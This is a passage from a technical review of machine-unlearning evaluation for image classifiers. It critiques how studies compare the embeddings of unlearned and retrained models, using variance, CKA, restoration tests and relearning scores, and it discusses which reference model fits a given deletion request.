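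The other eleven configurations are exceptions. Eight involve transformers, and ten involve the comparison with the retrained model, mostly in cosine terms, where the share ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. This is probably because subtracting a retrained model's value adds the same class-specific difference to all seven methods. With ten classes, seven methods and a correlation of 0.82, the 70 values carry only about as much information as $70/(1+6\times0.82)\approx12$ independent ones. Seven of the exceptions concern the forgotten class, and in all seven the effect kept its direction and remained significant ($p<10^{-4}$).

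Results from one method on ten classes are also likely to resemble each other, but this check does not address that dependence, and the model has no term for the method. Large differences between methods can even push the estimated class effect to zero. The tests also provide little evidence about architecture families in general, because each family has only two members.

### Length and direction

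*DISCERN* links the contrast to the shape of transformer embeddings, which lie close to a sphere around the origin, so their direction carries the class information. Euclidean variance, however, also falls when the embeddings get shorter without changing direction.

This explains the contradictory signs for Swin-T. Cosine similarity fell slightly relative to the original model, which by itself would increase the distance. The distance fell instead, so the embeddings probably became shorter. Relative to the retrained model, both measures show more concentrated embeddings in both transformers, so shorter embeddings alone can't explain the excess compactness.

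The sphere comes largely from LayerNorm, which many transformers apply just before the classifier. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes LayerNorm as subtracting the average of a vector's $d$ coordinates and then rescaling the vector to length $\sqrt d$. The network next multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the result stays on a sphere only if all the factors have the same absolute value. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small transformer with $d=128$ had an average embedding length of 12.67 after LayerNorm, close to $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$, and this average varied by 1% between seeds. Before LayerNorm, the average was 907 and varied by 15.5%. Measuring embeddings before LayerNorm would therefore bring back most of the variation in length. *GEODE* (2026) uses length to detect unfamiliar images, so it takes transformer features from before LayerNorm.

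However, not all transformers have embeddings of nearly constant length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that lengths varied strongly within and between classes in a Swin transformer and in three of four ViT-B/16 models. Lengths varied little in the fourth, but much more in another model fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained weights. The paper also measured how far each class's variance deviates from the variance pooled over all classes. Scaling every embedding to length 1 cut this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in the Swin model, so much of the apparent difference in spread between classes came from length.

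The evidence in *DISCERN* that convolutional networks differ in this respect is also weaker than it looks. The study calls a class near-spherical if the standard deviation of its embeddings' lengths is below 10% of their mean, and all transformer classes met this criterion. But the study skips this test for any class it has already found to be Gaussian, which was the case for 35 of the 40 convolutional classes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A Gaussian class can also be near-spherical. If it is centered on the origin with equal spread in 512 dimensions, the standard deviation of its embeddings' lengths is only about 3% of their mean.

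For EfficientNetV2-S on CIFAR-100, 93 of the 100 classes passed the sphere test, yet this combination had the largest cosine dispersion after unlearning. A near-spherical embedding space explains why the two distances can disagree, but it doesn't predict whether unlearning will concentrate a class.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Treating any tightening relative to the original model as residue would flag both transformers and clear ResNet-18, largely regardless of the unlearning method. Comparing against the retrained model is better, but deviations in both directions must count, because a class that is much looser than after retraining also fails to match, even though it no longer looks like a surviving cluster. Raw distances aren't comparable across networks, so a numerical cutoff chosen for one network can't be applied to another, and the larger Euclidean gaps in transformers don't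 prove that their unlearning is worse. In cosine terms, the gap for EfficientNetV2-S on CIFAR-100 (0.258) is larger than any for Swin-T.

The unlearning loss can also outweigh the effect of the architecture. *DISCERN*'s own method has two versions. The first pushes the forgotten class's score at least 10 below the highest other score. It dispersed the class in both convolutional networks but mostly concentrated it in the transformers. The second flattens the predictions over the retained classes, and it concentrated the class in eleven of the twelve combinations. Neither version reproduced the retrained model's geometry.

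### The direction and location of the mismatch

Yong and colleagues compare positions and movements instead of compactness. Their main experiment uses ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the forgotten class. For the forget set and the retain set separately, they measure how far the average embedding moves from the original model to the unlearned one. They then compare the direction of that movement with the direction from the original model to each of ten retrained models. They also compute CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images.

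The table omits two of the seven methods, both of which badly damaged accuracy on the retained classes. SSD weakens the weights most important for the forget set, and Amnesiac is a form of random labelling. POUR-P applies the orthogonal projection described earlier, and POUR-D trains the network.

| Model | CKA, forgotten class | Direction, forgotten class | Direction, retained classes | Distance moved by retained classes (retraining = 1) | Linear probe |
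|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 | not reported | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 2.6 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 1.8 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 0.8 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 | 1.2 | 70.2% |

A compactness score for the forgotten class would miss two ways in which SCRUB differs from retraining. The forgotten class moves in nearly the same direction as in retraining and only 7% farther, and the probe score is almost identical. But the average embedding of the retained classes moves 4.6 times as far as in retraining, in a partly opposite direction. The arrangement of the forgotten images also resembles that in a retrained model less than it did before unlearning, when the CKA was 0.580.

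Yong and colleagues tested whether such gaps could be due to chance by resampling the ten retrained models 10,000 times and counting how often each unlearned model fell outside the range of differences among them. For CKA on the forgotten class, this range was 0.777 to 0.836. All seven methods fell outside the range on all six diagnostics in at least 95% of the resamples, except POUR-P on the two diagnostics for retained classes. The held-out retrained model stayed within the range on five diagnostics, and its result on the sixth was inconclusive.

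Agreement in direction on the forgotten class is high partly because both movements start from the same point, the class's average in the original model, and so share a component. If that average and the two endpoints are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the movements is 0.5. If the endpoints are half as long as the average, it is 0.8. A method can therefore score well simply by moving the class away from where it was. The lower agreement on retained classes doesn't prove failure, since the held-out retrained model reached only 0.543 there, but SCRUB and SSD fall far below that.

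Yong and colleagues also located the mismatch by splitting each embedding into its component along the line on which retraining moved the class and the remainder at right angles to it. Along a single line, CKA is the squared correlation between the images' positions in two models. As controls, they repeated the calculation with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions between pairs of retrained models. In the original model, POUR-P and POUR-D, similarity was below both sets of controls along the retraining line and above them in the remaining dimensions. The pattern was weaker in SCRUB, and in Amnesiac the mismatch extended to the whole space.

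Variance can't detect every such difference. To prove that matching outputs don't guarantee matching embeddings, Yong and colleagues add the same vector to every forgotten embedding, in a direction the final classifier ignores. This moves the class without changing its variance. Silhouette and overlap could detect the move, but not its direction.

A larger mismatch didn't always mean easier recovery. When fine-tuned on five forgotten images, SSD regained 90% accuracy on the class in 25 to 35 epochs, while the seven of ten retrained models that succeeded took 44 to 48. Amnesiac had a much lower CKA than SSD but did not recover in any of three runs.

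The gap between unlearning and retraining appears in more than one architecture. Yong and colleagues found the same difference between forgotten and retained classes in a small vision transformer, though they had only one retrained model for comparison. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports poor representation-level results for gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn in both Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network.

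### Missing features

An unlearned model can also lack features that a retrained model would have learned. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives an example in which removing an arbitrarily small part of the data makes a different feature useful. The original model relies on a shortcut and never learns that feature, but the retrained model learns it. To match retraining, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model the new feature.

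They also prove what two models need to share if they are to keep agreeing during further training. Let the rows of $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_u$ be the retrained and unlearned embeddings of the same $N$ images, and suppose that both models give the same outputs. Now update only the final classifier, with one training step on a single image, and measure how far the outputs separate. Added up over all $N$ images, and corrected for the size of each step, the squared disagreement is

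$$\lVert\Phi_r\Phi_r^{\top}-\Phi_u\Phi_u^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

These matrices contain the inner products between all pairs of embeddings. The intra-class variance of the forgotten class is the average of the diagonal entries in its block minus the average of all entries in that block. This reduces the block to one number, so two models can have equal variances and still separate after a single step.

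Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from a small vision transformer. They described each feature by how strongly each image activates it, then matched the features of 20 retrained models with those of 20 unlearned ones. One score counts features of the retrained models that are missing from the unlearned ones, and another also counts features of the unlearned models that are missing from the retrained ones.

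Frozen networks that were missing more features tended to learn to classify flowers less accurately. Across the eight methods, the correlation between the missing-feature score and flower accuracy was −0.89. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained models, 80.4% after SalUn and 75.5% after random labelling. For SalUn, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random ones did not. A compactness score for the forgotten class could not have detected this loss, because the loss was on images of flowers.

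## When the retrained model still recognises the forgotten data

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reveal what unlearning left behind only if retraining removes that structure. On CIFAR-10 it mostly does, because a network learns little about one class from the other nine. But a retrained model may still recognise the class if earlier training data included it, or if the model was trained on many related classes. The two models can then give similar measurements even though the class is easy to recover from both.

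### Pretrained starting points

Many image classifiers start as a network that someone else trained on a huge image collection, which developers then fine-tune on their own data. To "retrain" such a classifier, researchers usually go back to the pretrained weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten class.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, including many kinds of bird. They fine-tuned one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They then removed birds from the first model and gas pumps from the second with twelve methods, including retraining from the pretrained weights.

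Their restoration test checks whether a class is merely suppressed at the output or gone from the inner layers as well:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer. This is a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once.
2. Select the 20 or 40 features that respond most selectively to the forgotten class. Switching these features off lowered the original model's accuracy on the class by at least 82.8 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.
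3. Pass the same image through the original and the unlearned model. For each selected feature $j$, replace the unlearned model's value $u_j$ with $u_j+\alpha(o_j-u_j)$, where $o_j$ is the original model's value.
4. Run the remaining layers of the unlearned model and check whether it now predicts the forgotten class.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration at layers 8 and 10 of the twelve-layer network. Before restoration, accuracy was below 10% for every method shown.

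| Method | CIFAR-10, layer 8 | CIFAR-10, layer 10 | ImageNette, layer 8 | ImageNette, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from pretrained weights | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse unlearning | 97.6% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| Random labelling | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100% |
| UNSIR | 38.5% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 82.3% |
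| Bad Teacher | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At layer 10, eight of the twelve methods, including retraining, exceed 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, and that features from pretraining survive even retraining.

The second conclusion is plausible, but the test is poor evidence for it because the restored signal comes from the original model, which recognises birds. With $\alpha=1$ the formula would copy the original model's values. The experiments used $\alpha=10$, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one becomes 15.5. The retrained model was also never trained on an image labelled "bird", so its training never linked any of its ten outputs to birds. Yet it classifies 99.4% of the images as "bird". Perhaps the amplified features make an image look unlike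 all nine retained classes, so the one unused output scores highest. Injecting equally large random features would test this explanation.

The test can also make the opposite error and count a method as deletion when it leaves every embedding unchanged. If unlearning leaves a layer exactly as it was, then $o_j=u_j$ and the formula changes nothing, so a method that altered only the final classifier would score 0%. This may explain the result for EU-K, which Jang and colleagues present as effective deletion. EU-K usually resets and retrains only the last $k$ layers. If those all come after layer 10, the layers in the table are identical to the original model's.

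Prototype recovery gives cleaner evidence about pretraining because it needs only the retrained model's own embeddings. Dehghani and colleagues ran the attack with five images per class. From a retrained Swin-T, it recovered 2.2% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and 72.0% on CIFAR-100. Probably only the CIFAR-100 model started from pretrained weights, since the original Swin-T was more accurate on CIFAR-100 (88.4%) than on CIFAR-10 (82.7%), even though CIFAR-100 is harder. Part of the increase in recovery must come from CIFAR-100 having more retained classes, because the rate also rose for ResNet-18, from 10.5% to 39.6%.

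If a retrained model can still recognise birds because of its pretraining, an unlearned model can match it perfectly and still recognise them too. A match then shows only that the fine-tuning images left nothing extra behind. Jang and colleagues therefore want unlearning to go further and reset or dampen the layers that encode the class.

The opposite view is that unlearning only has to match the retrained model. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026), for instance, defines the goal as matching that model in both outputs and internal representations. Golatkar and colleagues' definition also compares the altered model with one never trained on the forget set, and it doesn't limit what that second model may learn from other data.

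The correct reference model depends on what the deletion request covers. If a company has to delete its own bird photographs, the reference is the model retrained from the pretrained weights, and a method that destroys all knowledge of birds removes too much. If the request covers a person or class wherever it occurs, the pretraining images of that person or class belong to the forget set too. The reference then has to be a network pretrained again without them, and few researchers have the compute for that. A check that takes less compute is to measure the variance and silhouette score of the bird embeddings in the pretrained network before any fine-tuning. If birds already form a compact group there, a compact group after unlearning is not evidence that the fine-tuning images left a trace.

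### Forgetting a hundred ImageNet classes

A network trained from scratch can have a similar advantage if it learns enough other classes. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* tests several methods for removing 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. It scores each unlearned model separately on its accuracy and its embeddings.

The accuracy score has the same form as the original Tug-of-War score, but it covers four sets of images: the training and test images of the forgotten and of the retained classes.

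The representation score uses three other datasets: everyday objects (Office-Home), 200 species of bird (CUB) and a mixture of photographs and drawings (DomainNet-126). On each, a nearest-neighbour test labels an image by majority vote among the five most similar embeddings. The score multiplies one minus the gap in this test by the CKA between the unlearned and the retrained model. To compute linear CKA, subtract the mean embedding in each network, then let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$ in one network and $L_{ij}$ the same quantity in the other:

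$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The table's two scores for the original model follow from the study's formulas and its published accuracies and CKA values. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the retained class with the highest probability under the original model. DUCK moves each forgotten image's embedding towards the nearest other class.

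| Model | Accuracy score | Representation score | Average CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Original | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two rankings order the methods the same way except for fine-tuning, which moves up from sixth place to third. The original model has forgotten nothing, yet its representation score is better than those of contrastive unlearning, SCAR and SCRUB and almost as good as those of the best methods. With 900 classes left to learn from, the retrained model develops much the same features as the original, so the score mostly measures whether unlearning damaged the network.

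It is also unclear how high a CKA an unlearned model could reach. The retrained model scores 1 because the study compares it with itself. A second model retrained from another random seed would score lower. In Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the similarity between ten retrained models on the forgotten class was only about 0.78–0.84. If two retrained ResNet-50s had a CKA of about 0.85, this measure couldn't distinguish the original model from a retrained one. Every unlearned model in the study was also closer to the original than to the retrained model, but some of that closeness is unavoidable because unlearned models inherit the original's weights and the retrained model starts afresh.

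The t-SNE plots in the same study are a problem for the argument from a surviving cluster. In the retrained ResNet-50, the classes it never trained on still form distinct clusters, as they do in the original model. Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn scatter them across the whole map, but these methods also cut accuracy on retained test images from about 76% to between 11% and 19%. A rule that treated clusters as residue would fail the retrained model and pass three ruined ones. (Variance and silhouette on the full embeddings would be better evidence than the plots.)

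*Are We Truly Forgetting?* offers a good remedy by forgetting related classes together. It selects the 100 classes that most resemble one of the other datasets, rather than 100 at random, so that the retrained model has few related classes to learn from. The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy on the bird species.

| Model | 100 random classes forgotten | 100 classes closest to the bird images | 300 classes closest to the bird images |
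|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| DUCK | 39.0% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| Retrained | 36.9% | 23.9% | 14.0% |

When 300 related classes are forgotten, the gap between the original and the retrained model grows from 6.5 points to 29.4, which makes a residue much easier to detect. Pseudo-labelling closes only about a quarter of that gap, although its accuracy on the forgotten classes is 1%. Its accuracy on the retained classes is close to the retrained model's, so general damage can't account for the result. The network still tells bird species apart much better than one trained without the forgotten classes.

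The study repeated the random-class experiment with ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, but this time started both the original and the retrained models from ImageNet-21K weights. The retrained models therefore have the same weakness as the reference Jang and colleagues used.

### Excess recoverability

Instead of looking for a reference that knows nothing about the class, a researcher can subtract what the reference knows. Dehghani and colleagues do this with their Relearning Score, which summarises the audit with artificial embeddings. Let $R_f$ be the increase in accuracy on the forgotten class when the audit retrains the final classifier, and let $R_r$ be 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the retained classes. The score is their harmonic mean:

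$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

The excess, $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$, is the unlearned model's score minus the score of a model retrained without the same class. The table gives two cases from the paper for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Forgotten class, before → after the audit | Retained classes, before → after | RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles, random labelling | 14.0% → 80.4% | 91.5% → 91.1% | 0.80 |
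| Automobiles, retrained | 0.0% → 12.2% | 94.8% → 91.5% | 0.22 |
| Deer, random labelling | 9.0% → 70.7% | 91.4% → 90.4% | 0.76 |
| Deer, retrained | 0.0% → 54.1% | 94.8% → 91.6% | 0.69 |

For automobiles after random labelling, $R_f=0.804-0.140=0.664$ and $R_r=1-0.004=0.996$, so the score is 0.80, which is 0.58 above the retrained model's. Deer have a similar score after random labelling, 0.76, but it is only 0.07 above the retrained model's, because a network that has learned horses, dogs and cats can separate deer fairly well without having trained on them. Only the automobile score is therefore strong evidence of a residue.

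Even an excess of 0.07 may be due to chance. Dehghani and colleagues repeated the audit with three random seeds and found little variation in most cases, but they used the same trained networks each time, so it is unknown how much the score varies from one retraining to the next. Their main results also give the largest excess among the classes, which favours classes whose scores are high by chance. For plain fine-tuning, the largest excess is 0.18, for frogs, but the average over all ten classes is −0.01.

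A zero excess doesn't prove that the class is gone, either. In the same fine-tuned models, a linear probe recognised 92.6% of the forgotten test images on average, against 79.9% in the retrained models. $R_f$ also measures only the increase in accuracy, so a model that had forgotten nothing would score close to 0. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy before the audit.

Subtracting the retrained model's score corrects for general features but not for traces of the unlearning procedure. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten images. In the paper's t-SNE plot for horses, this squeezes the class into a compact region. Bad Teacher's scores across the ten classes run from 0.79 to 0.98. The audit relabels the artificial embeddings that the classifier is least sure about, and after Bad Teacher, the model's average confidence is 0.26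 on forgotten images and 0.96 on correctly classified retained ones. The method has moved the class into the kind of region that the audit relabels, so the unlearned model could score far above the retrained one even if it retained no other knowledge of the class.

Subtracting the retrained model's accuracy also leaves little room for an excess when that accuracy is high. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, the audit raised the retrained models' accuracy on the forgotten class to 84.6% on average, and the largest excess for any method and class was 0.24. On CIFAR-10, where the retrained models reached about 12%, the largest excess was 0.98.

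### Single records and faces

Many deletion requests concern one person's records rather than a whole class. Cosma and Finke propose several measures for this case and rely mainly on two, $M_2$ and $M_4$. They tested both on small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, such as income and heart disease records, using random forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%.

$M_2$ needs a retrained model. Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the unlearned and the retrained model's embeddings of record $x$. Then

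$$M_2=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_f}s(x)-\operatorname*{median}_{x\in D_r}s(x).$$

A negative value is supposed to mean that the two models disagree more about forgotten records than about retained ones. The average was negative for all four main methods at every forget-set size, and significantly so in 10 of 12 cases. But it was tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

Subtracting a median from a mean can produce such values without any residue. Suppose the retained and forgotten records both have similarities of 0.990, 0.999 and 0.999. The mean is 0.996 and the median is 0.999, so $M_2=-0.003$. The retained records in the study have a similar tail of low similarities. When means were used for both groups, only 3 of the 12 cases remained significant and 5 changed sign. Cosma and Finke checked that $M_2$ is about zero between independently retrained models, but those pairs started from different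 weights and had a much lower typical similarity, so the check doesn't rule out this bias.

$M_2$ also works only if the original and the retrained model share their starting weights. Two networks can learn the same features in different coordinates, which makes the cosine similarity between them low even though the features match. The average similarity between the original and the retrained model was 0.993 with shared starting weights, while the similarity for retrained models with different starting weights was only 0.431. Shared starting weights weren't enough when the networks trained on small batches in varying order, and $M_2$ then became positive for three of the four methods.

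$M_4$ needs no retrained model. It measures each forgotten record's similarity to its nearest retained record, then ranks that similarity among the retained records' own nearest-neighbour similarities. If 80% of the retained records have a nearest neighbour no closer than the forgotten record's, that record's $M_4$ is 0.80. Cosma and Finke treat an average of 0.50 as the null value, higher averages as a sign of memorisation, and lower ones as a sign that unlearning pushed the records too far away.

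If the forget set is drawn at random, the original model should score about 0.50 however much it has memorised, because it trained on the forgotten and retained records in the same way. The original image classifiers in the study score between 0.49 and 0.51 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The random choice of images is enough to explain these scores, although Cosma and Finke conclude that memorisation in these classifiers is weak or absent.

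In their experiment on faces, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify gender in 4,324 photographs of 158 people. They made each forget set from all the photographs of selected people rather than choosing photographs at random. Before unlearning, $M_4$ was 0.94, 0.77 and 0.73 for forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. After fine-tuning it was 0.87, 0.73 and 0.75, and SCRUB overshot 0.50 on the smallest set, lowering $M_4$ to 0.24. They take the high values as proof that the network had memorised identities, and report that no method returned $M_4$ to 0.50.

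But memorised identities should *lower* $M_4$. The retained images usually include other photographs of a retained person, but none of a forgotten person. If the network grouped photographs by person, retained photographs would tend to have closer neighbours, and forgotten ones would rank below 0.50. A value of 0.94 suggests that the selected people's embeddings are unusually typical for this network, perhaps because they lie in the densest part of one gender's cluster.

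The study doesn't report the retrained model's $M_4$ for faces, which would help show whether the unlearned model's values reflect a residue of the forgotten data. $M_2$, which does use the retrained model, was close to zero for faces but varied widely. On the tabular data with 5% forgotten, retrained and unlearned models had much the same $M_4$ values, and Cosma and Finke attribute the departures from 0.50 to the geometry of each dataset. Retrained and unlearned models may also have similar $M_4$ values for faces, in which case those values are not evidence of a residue.

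Cosma and Finke report no exploitable risk for a tabular classifier that exposes its predictions but not its embeddings. A simple membership inference attack averaged 49–54% accuracy on the unlearned models and 49–53% on the retrained ones. They expect more danger where outsiders can see embeddings, for example through a search service, and they name re-identification as the risk for faces. They didn't test an attack of that kind.

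### Choosing the reference

The right reference depends on the explanation that a researcher needs to rule out.

| Alternative explanation | Reference that tests it |
|---|---|
| Two trainings never give the same network | Several retrained models from different seeds |
| Two networks use different coordinates for the same features | A retrained model with the original's starting weights |
| The network groups any unfamiliar images this well | Several classes or people it never trained on |
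| Pretraining had already taught the class | The pretrained network before fine-tuning |

Variance, silhouette and CKA don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so for these measures it matters most to retrain with several seeds. Measures that compare a record's position in two networks need both networks to start from the same weights. A single pair of such networks can't show how much the result varies by chance, so the researcher should repeat the whole comparison with a new original and a new retrained model for each seed, as Cosma and Finke did for ten seeds.

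Classes that the network never trained on are the easiest of the four options to use, because they need no retraining and can come from another dataset. They are also the only option available to an outsider testing a released model. But one such class isn't enough. Dehghani and colleagues report Relearning Scores for retrained models that range from 0.22 for automobiles to 0.69 for deer, so a single badly chosen comparison class could hide a large residue or make one appear where there is none. The comparison classes should resemble the retained classes about as closely as the forgotten class does.
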